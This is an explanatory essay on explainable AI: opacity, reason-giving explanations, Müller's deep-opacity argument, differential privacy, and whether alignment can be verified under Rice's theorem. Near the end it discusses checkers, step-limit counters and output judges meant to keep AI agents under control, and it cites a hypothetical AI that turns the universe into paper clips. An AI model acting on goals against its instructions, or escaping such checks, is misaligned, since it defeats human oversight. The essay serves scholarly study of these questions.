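# Explainable AI and its limits when a system's future behaviour cannot be known

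## What is an AI explanation meant to do, and when does it justify a decision?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. Researchers had this aim before the term existed. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most of today's systems learn from data instead of following such rules, and often even their developers cannot say why a given input led to a given output. XAI tries to provide explanations so that people can check the decisions that rest on these systems, justify them, and contest them when they are wrong. The philosopher Vincent Müller doubts that it can do all of this. He argues that even experts cannot know what some systems might do, and that for those systems no explanation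 can supply all the justification people ask for.

Suppose a bank uses a trained model to score loan applications. An applicant enters her income, debts, age, postcode and a few dozen other facts. The model returns a score below the bank's cut-off, the bank turns her down, and she asks why. If the bank had instead applied a rule that someone had chosen and written down, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, it could tell her the rule and she could check her figures against it.

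Nobody writes down the rule that a trained model follows. Developers gather records of past loans, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) in which xᵢ lists the facts about a borrower and yᵢ records whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the records closely. In a linear model the result is still legible:

score = w₁ · income + w₂ · debts + w₃ · age + …

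In a linear scoring model, each weight is the amount the score changes when its item rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A neural network stacks such weighted sums in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a signal to the next layer, with a strength that depends on the total. The effect of an extra thousand in income on the score therefore depends on everything else on the form, and no single weight represents income.

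In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli describes a small network for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, with 80 input variables followed by layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, the network has 1,360 weights, not counting those leading to the output. Large language models have hundreds of billions. A bank could give an applicant all of its model's weights, and she would then have what Zerilli, borrowing a phrase from David Leslie, calls a "mathematical glass box". She could recompute her score exactly and still not know what had counted against her.

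### Opacity

Philosophers of science met a similar difficulty with computer simulations, where a machine performs far more steps than any scientist can follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that much of the later discussion uses. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X, by its nature, cannot know them all.

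Opacity depends on both the agent and the time. The bank's model may be opaque to the applicant only because the bank keeps it secret, or it may be opaque to the bank's own developers as well. Writers on AI have since classified opacity along these lines. A better method next year might also let people understand a model that is opaque today. What counts as "relevant" varies too. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs spelled out and another finds too trivial to mention.

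Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the definition more exact by treating the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, an argument that leads from premises to the result. An agent can fail to know these steps in two ways. She may have no access to them, because the machine generates and discards them too fast. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning that she cannot check them all in the time a person actually has. Their example of a process that is not opaque is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who already knows how the processor's circuits work and can therefore account for every step.

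The small prison network is an awkward case for this reading. A clerk with a calculator could check its 1,360 multiplications in a few days, so the steps are both accessible and surveyable, but the clerk would have no better idea why the network rated a given prisoner high-risk. The network is transparent if the relevant elements are the arithmetic, but opaque if they are the generalisations about prisoners that the weights jointly encode. The aim of XAI is mostly to explain the generalisations a model encodes, which is why publishing its parameters does so little to help the person affected by a decision.

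Durán and Formanek are concerned with what entitles a scientist to *believe* a result. The bank, too, should have grounds for believing that the applicant is likely to default. But it must also justify refusing her, because it could be right about the risk and still wrong to refuse, for instance if it reached its estimate by using a characteristic that the law forbids it to use. From here on, justification means reasons that show a decision, or the use of a system, to be acceptable.

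### Who asks, and for what

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate XAI, defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. The bank could score applications with an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. If it keeps its neural network, it can run a separate method after training to produce a *post-hoc* explanation, such as a score for each item on the form (a feature attribution) or a statement that the applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 less in debt (a counterfactual). A *local* explanation covers only her refusal, while a *global* one describes how the model treats applications of every kind. The two can differ, since debt may have led to her refusal even though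 income matters more across the bank's customers as a whole. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) states that explanations are always for someone and about something. In a loan refusal, the applicant wants to know whether she has grounds to complain, or what she could change before applying again. The loan officer must decide whether to follow the system's score or override it. An auditor cares less about one refusal than about the pattern across thousands, and looks for factors that the bank should not use. The developer looks for faults, which may be in a part of the network that would mean nothing to the other three. A one-sentence local explanation of the refusal might serve the applicant well but be nearly useless to the auditor.

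The loan officer also has a moral need for an explanation. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, a paper by Baum and colleagues, starts from the concern that nobody may be properly responsible for a decision settled by a machine's output. Often the remedy is a human in the loop who answers for the particular decision. But people are responsible only for what they do with some understanding, so an officer who refuses a loan because the screen is red can hardly answer for the refusal. The officer needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and the paper argues that explanations in the form of reasons are often best suited to this purpose.

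### Causes and justifications

Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that the model weighed her postcode and that she would have passed with a different one. This explains what caused the refusal but does not by itself justify it. If postcodes in her city follow ethnic lines, this accurate explanation is her best evidence that the bank has treated her unfairly.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish two questions that an applicant may be asking with "why?" A descriptive explanation answers the first, how the outcome came about. Answering the second, why the outcome is *right*, requires connecting the system's behaviour with goals and principles that the applicant could examine. Most XAI methods address only the first question.

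Fully understanding how an algorithm reaches a decision does not make the decision justified. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People lose trust in this algorithm because they can see exactly how it works.

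An explanation can therefore reveal a fault more easily than it can rule one out. The refusal is unjustified if an improper factor made the difference, but a list of proper factors is not enough to justify it, because the list may have left something out. Zerilli, who defends such methods, concedes that they work poorly when many features contribute about equally. A short list then predicts the model's behaviour badly, and a complete one is too long to use.

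A faithful explanation sometimes leaves open whether a decision is justified. Zerilli discusses a system that associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, so more of them recover. The association alone suggests that asthmatic patients need less attention, but advice to send them home on that basis would withdraw the care that probably helped them recover. Recognising this requires knowledge of hospitals that an explanation of the model doesn't provide. Where no such knowledge exists, a reviewer may have a good explanation and still be unable to tell whether the factor it names is a good reason for the decision.

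Philosophers of action describe this difference using the terms *motivating reason* and *normative reason*. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved an agent to act, whatever its merits. A normative reason counts in favour of the act by some standard. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it. His motivating reason fully explains the donation, since donating is an effective way to find out whether he is infected. It does not justify donating, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

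A good normative reason for a decision can also exist without having influenced it. A loan officer might turn the applicant down out of personal dislike, even though the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal. Whether the applicant then has a complaint is disputed. Babic and colleagues think she is owed a sound justification, not an account of what went on inside the decision-maker, human or machine. The other possible view is that a reason that played no part in a decision is only an excuse for it.

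### Does XAI give reasons?

Zerilli thinks that when an XAI method reports that high debts lowered a loan applicant's score, it often comes close enough to giving the model's reason for refusing her, in the sense in which a loan officer has reasons. He concedes that XAI tends to give up completeness, and sometimes fidelity to the model's actual computations, to produce something the person affected can understand. Critics treat this as a defect, but Zerilli answers that explanations between people have always worked this way. For example, if a judge passed a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, people assess the sentence using those reasons, without examining her brain.

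The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to see whether this helps predict its behaviour. It helps a great deal with a chess program. If we assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, we can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top few. The same assumption then explains the move in a form that anyone who knows chess can evaluate.

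In the loan model, the entries on the form serve as beliefs about the applicant, and the generalisations the network learned in training (something like "debts above m with income below n lead to default") serve as background beliefs. The model's "desire" is only to predict who will default, and Zerilli admits that the desires of such systems are rather trivial. He does not claim that the network has beliefs in any deeper sense. The description is worth using if it helps people predict the model's outputs.

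He sets two conditions that, in many cases, are together enough for assessing a decision. The explanation must be brief enough for the person to understand. It must also track the system's behaviour closely enough for that person to predict outputs significantly better than chance, even for new inputs. These predictions test the explanation. If the application was really rejected because of debts, a similar application with similar debts should be rejected too.

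Zerilli's neatest example is an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. Expressed as a belief, its reasoning is that snow indicates a wolf and there is snow here, so this is a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not part of a wolf can reject this reason without knowing more about the network. Zerilli cautions that explanations of this sort only *purport* to justify a decision, and that the person evaluating them has to supply the standards of sound lending or fair sentencing.

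A parity argument holds that when a model replaces a loan officer, it would be odd to demand a deeper explanation from the model than from the officer, whose brain is no easier to inspect than a network. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses a similar argument in law, the "universal inscrutability argument", and the objection that it neglects motivating reasons and normative justification. But a person who gives a reason tends to bind herself by it, and this difference from the model seems to matter. After telling one applicant that his debts were too high, the officer is under some pressure from her colleagues and her conscience to treat the next applicant's debts the same way. A post-hoc explanation puts no such pressure on the model it describes.

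Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that XAI can give a system's reasons for its outputs, and names Zerilli and Baum and colleagues as defenders of that idea. He argues that XAI fits neither of the two main families of philosophical accounts of reason explanation. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose an agent to act. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to *favour* the action, and it is unclear what inside a black-box model could amount to doing that. For example, a weight in a lending model can lower the score when a certain postcode appears, even if nothing in the network treats the postcode as a reason not to lend.

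On the second family of views, to give someone's reasons is to interpret the person, showing the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever offers the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought this worth doing, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A loan officer who is asked why the postcode matters may say that arrears in that district are high and that the bank cannot afford another bad year. A table of feature scores contains no such further answer. Graff concludes that XAI outputs are better understood as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations, and that presenting them as reasons risks raising false expectations and possibly over-reliance, the habit of following a system's output when it is wrong. For example, an officer who reads "refused because of high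 debts" may take it for a colleague's considered view, and assume that a colleague would have noticed anything odd about the case. Only experiments with users can settle whether people behave this way.

Graff seems to be right on the narrower question, though Zerilli's practical conclusion does not depend on all of his argument. Zerilli allows that an explanation that does not mention beliefs or desires would work equally well, provided that it is brief and predicts accurately. "The postcode lowered the score" is such an explanation. It is purely causal, and it gives the applicant enough to object. It does not tell her why a postcode should count against anyone. The bank has to explain that, because it chose the data and the cut-off. Similarly, if XAI gives the loan officer only causes, she has to find the reasons herself before she can answer for the refusal.

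Zerilli's tolerance for idealised explanations is harder to accept. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race, which the model never received, would be somewhat misleading, he says, but still valuable so long as it predicted the scores. In the bank example, a similar explanation would tell an applicant that refusals follow ethnic lines, which is important to know. But if she then complained that the bank used her ethnicity, the bank could truthfully reply that the form never asked for it, and her complaint would fail on the facts. An explanation that predicts decisions can therefore expose a pattern, but an applicant needs to know the actual cause to contest a particular decision.

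Predictions are also much easier to check for some systems than for others. The loan model takes a fixed form and returns one number, so an auditor can test a proposed explanation on ten thousand old applications and count how often it predicts the score correctly. Zerilli also judges this kind of system too simple to have hidden motives. For a system that accepts any text and can respond by writing or acting in countless ways, there is no comparable set of test cases. If Müller is right that even experts cannot know what some systems might do, then nobody can establish that an explanation tracks those systems' behaviour, and Zerilli's second condition is not met.

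## What is deep opacity, and does the argument from it succeed?

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) starts from privacy. European data-protection law makes informed consent one of several grounds on which an organisation may use personal data, and gives people a right, of disputed extent, to an explanation of certain automated decisions. People already expect each other to be able to justify what they do, at least to some extent, and Müller takes these rules to reflect that expectation. Opacity matters to him because it can leave people without the knowledge they need to meet it.

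### Three kinds of opacity

Like Humphreys, Müller treats opacity as relative to a person, and he distinguishes three kinds. In *shallow* opacity, the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, though the organisation that runs it could find out. For example, a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". Shallow opacity has more to do with power than with technology, and it can happen with any software, including a program that applies a simple written rule.

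In *standard* opacity, the experts do not know either. The usual case is a neural network such as the bank's. It learns patterns during training, but the programmers do not know how those patterns came about.

*Deep* opacity remains even when experts use the best methods and make their best efforts. Müller illustrates it with datasets. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its patient records and releases them for research. Even if every method the hospital tried failed to trace a record back to a patient, it cannot know whether someone will succeed in ten years with a better method or a second dataset not yet published. One rare entry may be enough. Nationality reveals little about most patients, but if only one patient in the region holds a particular passport, it identifies her and links her to everything else in that record.

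Data can also reveal facts about people that they do not know themselves. Hospitals monitor the heart activity, blood oxygen and other signs of premature babies, and they used to discard almost all of the readings. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found patterns that appeared before any symptoms of potentially fatal conditions. A parent who had agreed to the monitoring could not have foreseen that the readings would show this. The discovery saved lives, but similar analysis of other data can reveal a person's political views or sexual preferences.

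Müller lists questions to which, he argues, no analyst can give a justified answer, even with perfect expert knowledge:

- Do these data include information about me, or personal information about anyone?
- Can you give me access to all the data about me?
- Do these data include one particular piece of information?
- Is this dataset anonymous, and could someone deanonymise it?
- What information can anyone derive from these data?

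This is slightly too strong. An analyst who finds the patient's name in the file has shown that it includes information about her, and one who traces a record to the person it describes has shown that the dataset is not anonymous. Only the reassuring answers cannot be established. The claim that nobody could ever identify the patient covers all possible methods and all the other data that someone might combine with these, so no number of failed attempts can prove it. But consent and promises of anonymity depend on the reassuring answers.

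Shallow and standard opacity concern how a system arrived at an output, but deep opacity, as Müller explains it, concerns what a body of information contains, so the three kinds are not steps on one scale. A spreadsheet of birth dates and postcodes can be deeply opaque in this sense, even though anyone can read it and no neural network is involved.

### The argument

Müller (2021), in *Deep opacity undermines data protection and explainable artificial intelligence*, gave the argument in outline, and the later chapter fills it in. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

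1. People must be able to justify certain judgments, such as a patient's consent to the use of her records or a hospital's assurance that the records are anonymous.
2. To justify such a judgment, a person must know at least the main implications of acting on it.
3. Under deep opacity, nobody can know those implications.
4. Therefore, under deep opacity, nobody can justify those judgments.

Müller adds that big data analytics, by definition, always involves deep opacity. He concludes that it both increases the potential for harm and makes the usual remedies less effective.

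The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2, on knowing the main implications, is most plausible for consent, since consent is hardly informed if the person has no idea what she is agreeing to. Müller also holds that nobody can be responsible for what they cannot know. He discusses the trial of the runner Oscar Pistorius, who in 2013 shot his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp, through a closed toilet door and claimed he had mistaken her for a burglar. Pistorius's sentence depended on what he had believed and what he should have known.

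The same case shows that ignorance may excuse little. By his own account, Pistorius fired without knowing who was behind the door. The courts still found him guilty, first of culpable homicide, for negligence, and later of murder, for intending to kill whoever was in the room. A hospital that publishes records knowing that it cannot tell what they will reveal is in a somewhat similar position. It might escape blame for the particular disclosure that follows, but it would still be responsible for publishing the records despite not knowing what they would reveal.

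### From data to behaviour

Müller defines deep opacity by what a system "might do", but his reasons concern what people might learn from data by using future methods or combining it with other data. The claim about data does not imply the claim about systems, because what people can learn from a dataset depends partly on methods and other data that do not exist yet, while a trained model with fixed parameters is already complete. The bank's staff can learn what their model will do with a given application by running it on that application.

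Applying the argument to a model's behaviour therefore requires the extra premise that experts cannot learn from testing or inspection how the system will behave, in the respects that matter, across the situations it will meet. Müller does not argue for this. The experts' ignorance would also have a different source, because a fixed model accepts more possible inputs than anyone can try, and nobody knows in advance which of them will arrive.

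Some systems are more like the dataset. Müller notes that learning systems typically keep changing as new data and feedback come in, so what such a system will be like next year depends on data that nobody has collected yet. A chatbot also resembles the dataset because its users keep inventing new kinds of request, and a new request may produce behaviour that no earlier one did, much as a new method of analysis can reveal new facts in old records.

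The extra premise is least plausible for a loan model, which can only return a number, though it may be wrong or unfair. An assistant that writes text and operates other software can go wrong in far more ways. Whether the premise holds for either depends on what testing and mathematics can establish about a trained model in advance.

### Past decisions and future use

Müller introduces the problem with a customer who asks why her credit card application was rejected. The bank has already made the decision, so to explain it, the bank has to account for only one input, one output and one set of parameters, all fixed. Suppose the bank shows that missed payments lowered her score and that she would have passed without them. This explanation could be entirely faithful without letting the bank predict how the model will score next year's applicants, some of whom will have combinations of entries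 that no past applicant had.

Müller names informed consent and the right to an explanation as the two legal demands most relevant to opacity. Deep opacity threatens informed consent because a patient consents before anyone uses her data, so her consent has to be based on what may happen later. It does not prevent anyone from explaining a past decision. Where experts cannot explain one, the obstacle is standard opacity.

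The threat to XAI is therefore narrower than it first appears. A method that explains single outputs can work well on a system whose future behaviour nobody knows, and it may give a customer everything she needs to contest a refusal. But a manager deciding whether to deploy the system needs more than explanations of single outputs. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* supports this, arguing that meeting demands such as safety requires understanding how trained systems work as a whole.

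Sometimes, though, the justification of a past decision depends on what people could foresee when they made it. The customer might accept that the bank refused her because of missed payments and still object that it should not have used a system that nobody could vouch for. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes an untested drug does wrong even if the patient recovers and chemists can explain exactly why.

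### Acting on partial knowledge

People never know all the consequences of their actions, and we do not usually call those actions unjustified for that reason. Müller grants most of this. He says that people ask for justification only "to an extent", and ask for more when the stakes are high. He also cites Dennett's work on the "frame problem", the difficulty of telling in advance which knowledge will be relevant to an action.

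This is presumably why Müller requires knowledge of only the *main* implications. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how it will go. The surgeon tells her that, say, two patients in a hundred get an infection and one in a thousand dies, and she decides on that basis.

A defender of Müller can answer that the surgeon's figures come from earlier patients who had the same operation, whereas there are no earlier cases of a method that does not exist yet. The hospital that releases its records cannot list everything they might reveal, let alone say how often each thing will happen, so it cannot give its patients the kind of information the surgeon gives.

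But people can also act responsibly without such figures, by limiting what can go wrong. The hospital could release fewer details, keep the records on its own computers, admit only researchers who sign an agreement, and tell patients plainly that nobody can foresee what later methods will find. A patient who agrees on these terms knows that part of the risk is unknown, which is important to her choice. Müller himself quotes a guide to anonymisation by Elliot and colleagues, who say it is equally easy to call anonymisation impossible and to be complacent about it, but harder to evaluate the risk realistically. These precautions protect patients much less if the records are released publicly, because nobody can recall the copies.

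The appeal to degrees of justification therefore refutes the claim that nobody can justify *any* judgment of this kind, but it does not justify unqualified assurances. A hospital that says of a public dataset "these records are anonymous, and always will be" claims knowledge it does not have. It could justifiably say that it knows of no way to identify the patients and that only certain researchers will have access.

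### The comparison with people

Humans are also opaque, both to each other and to themselves. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly concluded that people are troubled by opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

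*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues that is often cited in this debate. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

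Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she sees another man with bushy eyebrows, she diagnoses him with sleep apnoea. She may be unaware of any bias, and a medical board would have little evidence of why she made the diagnosis. But a neural network's computations are all explicit and could in theory be printed out. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

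Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the double-standard argument from two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent. One could extend this to Müller's argument by arguing that people cannot reliably foresee their own conduct, yet society lets them practise medicine and approve loans, so it seems unfair to demand such foresight about machines.

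This does little to weaken the argument about data, because the hospital's ignorance of future methods does not come from using a machine. An archivist with the same records on paper would know no more about what they might one day reveal, so she would be just as unjustified in promising permanent anonymity.

Hill argues that even if humans and AI systems are equally transparent, what matters is whether their opaque processes are stable, uniform and safe. Human decision processes evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much alike from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will discriminate in familiar ways, while a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill's extreme example is a hypothetical AI that fulfils its instructions in a strange way, by turning the universe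 into paper clips. A human official's mental processes, though also opaque, would not lead to that choice.

Hill gives no measurements to show that human conduct is more stable, but his comparison seems to be the relevant one. A manager who cannot inspect a colleague's brain can still work with that colleague because she has a fair idea of the range of things colleagues do. Two decision-makers can be equally hard to inspect and still differ greatly in how well others know what they might do.

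Peters uses philosophical research on "mindshaping" to explain why people, unlike AI explanation systems, tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. On this view, people who ascribe a belief or a reason to themselves often commit to thinking and acting accordingly, which makes them more predictable to others. Even an invented reason could then become accurate. For example, a participant who says that she chose a face for its smile might favour smiles the next time.

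Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than a machine's, and he points out that Zerilli and colleagues' evidence that people are frequently mistaken about their motives does not rule this out. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. If AI systems are harder to predict than people, the charge of a double standard fails. But that condition is close to the extra premise about behaviour, which Müller does not argue for.

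### Guarantees against every future method

Müller says that we can know only what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset. This is false of data collected by *randomised response*, a version of which he describes at the end of his chapter.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person tosses a coin where nobody can see it. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The chances of a reported "yes" are then:

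P(reports yes, if the truth is yes) = ½ + ½ · ½ = 0.75

P(reports yes, if the truth is no) = ½ · ½ = 0.25

Now suppose that an employer gets hold of the answer of one respondent, Anna, and it is "yes". By Bayes' rule, the odds that she has taken drugs become:

odds after = odds before · (0.75 / 0.25) = odds before · 3

A "no" would divide the odds by 3. If the employer had thought it 10 per cent likely that she had taken drugs (odds of 1 to 9), a "yes" would raise this to 25 per cent (3 to 9) and a "no" would lower it to just under 4 per cent (1 to 27).

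Ten years later, another database leaks, which alone would make the employer 50 per cent sure. Anna's "yes" then takes him to 75 per cent. The leak has changed the odds he starts from, but her answer can still only multiply them by 3, because the coin tosses were independent of everything else about Anna and nobody recorded them. For the same reason, no future method of analysis can extract more from her answer.

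The researchers can still learn what they wanted to know. If p is the true share of people who have taken drugs and r is the share who report "yes", then:

r = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

p = 2r − 0.5

If 40 per cent report "yes", the estimate of the true rate is 30 per cent. Of the 1,000 respondents, about 300 would have a true "yes", and 225 of them would report it. Another 175 reports of "yes" would come from the remaining 700, for a total of 400. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, so in this example the researchers would need about four and a half times as many respondents to match the precision of a survey in which everyone answered directly and honestly.

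Randomised response is a simple case of *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the chances of any result. In the general definition, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and M is a procedure that produces a result from a dataset. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

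In the drug survey e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and a noisier result. An organisation can also keep the true data and add noise to each answer it gives out, but then people have to trust the organisation with it. When noise is added at the source, as in Anna's survey, the organisation never holds the true answers. According to Müller, Apple apparently uses this "local" form to collect data from iPhones.

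Müller says the guarantee means that no method can lead from public output back to an individual's private data. That is a little too strong, since the employer did learn something from Anna's answer. Repetition weakens the protection further. If Anna answered the same question five times with fresh coin tosses and reported "yes" each time, the odds would grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the employer's estimate would rise from 10 to 96 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't cover conclusions about groups. If the survey shows that drug use is common in Anna's occupation, the employer may suspect her even if she never took part.

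Even so, Anna can know one of the main implications of taking part before she answers, and it will hold whatever methods or data appear later. Premise 3 assumes that nobody can have such knowledge under big data analytics. Either Anna's survey is not deeply opaque, so big data analytics does not by definition involve deep opacity, or it is deeply opaque and premise 3 is false.

Müller's best reply is that the guarantee is hard to provide. He says that avoiding deep opacity would require massive changes in data science, in particular avoiding identifiable data altogether. A hospital cannot treat its patients using randomised records, and it is too late to randomise records that others have already copied. So the argument still applies to identifiable data that organisations have collected and shared without such protection.

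An organisation can limit a model's behaviour from outside in a comparable way. If the bank's software blocks every refusal that lacks an officer's signature, no unsigned refusal will go out, whatever the model's weights are. But the bank cannot predict from this rule how the model will score anyone. To predict scores by understanding the model, the experts would have to overcome its standard opacity.

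### Can experts remove a network's opacity?

A post at Crooked Timber (2026) treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of following the steps that led to it, but allows that opacity might instead lie in the nature of the process. Peters reports a common view of the second kind, that the opacity of some networks is "in-principle" because their parts interact in such complicated ways. Søgaard asks which properties of neural networks make them opaque.

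He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who have inspected it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. He considers five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity: the number of parameters, the use of continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and training on small batches of data in a certain order.

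Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that people find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree is nonlinear, yet anyone can follow it, so nonlinearity is not enough. Nobody could follow a tree with a million nested if-then rules, and he concludes that size alone is sufficient for inference-opacity. He has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque. Training in a particular order is sufficient for training-opacity, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order.

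The test relies on Søgaard's own judgment of what people can follow, and he admits that he has no proof that size is the *only* source of inference-opacity. If he is right, though, experts can reduce this opacity by summarising a large model with a smaller one. The best summary is the one that minimises:

(disagreement between the summary and the model, added up over n inputs) + λ · (number of parameters in the summary)

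A high λ favours brevity over faithfulness, and a low λ does the opposite. Making a summary short enough to understand can make it much less faithful. Some methods remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that began with a million still has 50,000, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Training-opacity is harder to reduce because doing so requires the complete training history. Søgaard compares this to asking how someone came to be the person they are. But developers could in principle keep such a history, so he treats both kinds of opacity as practical difficulties.

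Reducing inference-opacity in this way would not by itself remove deep opacity about behaviour. The formula measures disagreement over n chosen inputs. A summary could agree with the bank's model on every application in the archive and disagree with it on the first unusual one next year. The summary's reliability therefore depends on how closely future applications resemble those the bank used to make it.

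## Can anyone know in advance what a trained model will do?

Müller's argument extends from data to behaviour only if experts cannot learn in advance how a system will behave in the respects that matter. Some writers defend this premise with theorems that they say show no procedure could settle such questions. A weaker defence is that procedures exist but would take too long. A third is that behaviour depends on events that have not happened yet. However, developers can sometimes forecast how often a model will misbehave, even when they cannot say on which occasion, and this is evidence against the premise.

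### Undecidability

A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers "never produces a forbidden output" but not "has fewer than a thousand lines", which concerns the program's text rather than its behaviour.

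*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a program designed to contradict predictions about itself. Suppose an algorithm V could inspect any program and report correctly whether all its outputs are acceptable. A programmer could then write a program M′ that runs a copy of V on M′'s own code. If V reports that M′ is safe, M′ produces a forbidden output, and if V reports that it is unsafe, M′ produces only acceptable ones. V is wrong either way, so no such V can exist.

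M′ has to be able to run its own examiner, which a bank's loan model cannot do. The loan model performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications on a form of fixed length, then stops. If the form is L bits long, there are 2^L possible forms, and an examiner could in principle run the model on every one. Melo and colleagues therefore call the question decidable for such networks, though intractable. The same is true of a language model that reads a limited amount of text and has to stop after a set number of words.

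The answer is less clear for agents. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of Melo and colleagues' paper, describes a program that repeatedly calls a language model and feeds the results back to it. Each call ends, but nothing guarantees that the loop will. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), even networks only four units wide become Turing complete when applied repeatedly, meaning that they can carry out any computation that any program can. Strictly, this requires numbers of unlimited precision, since a machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. But an agent that can save files and use other computers has no obvious fixed limit on its memory, so Rice's theorem is a reasonable guide to what anyone can prove about it.

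Melo and colleagues propose restoring decidability with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The number must be fixed because halting alone is not enough. For example, suppose a program reads a number n, runs a second program for n steps, and outputs "harm" if the second program has finished by then. The first program halts on every input, but determining whether it will ever output "harm" requires solving the halting problem for the second. A fixed step limit avoids this problem because the program can read only a limited amount of input.

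### Can designers avoid the theorem?

These results entered a dispute about AI alignment, the aim of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026; preprint 2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. They propose letting agents with different aims keep each other in check. As evidence, they had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments, in which open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The debates measured how easily models can be swayed, which has no bearing on the theorem. Undecidability alone also doesn't make misalignment inevitable. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but some individual programs can still be verified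 easily, such as one that answers "no" to everything.

Melo and colleagues argue that designers can avoid having to check an arbitrary program by starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of verified systems. Designers can also attach a judge, a function that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so that the resulting system satisfies the judge by construction. Their example is modest, a function that keeps an image classifier's confidence between 0 and 1. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and nobody has a comparably precise definition of harmful advice.

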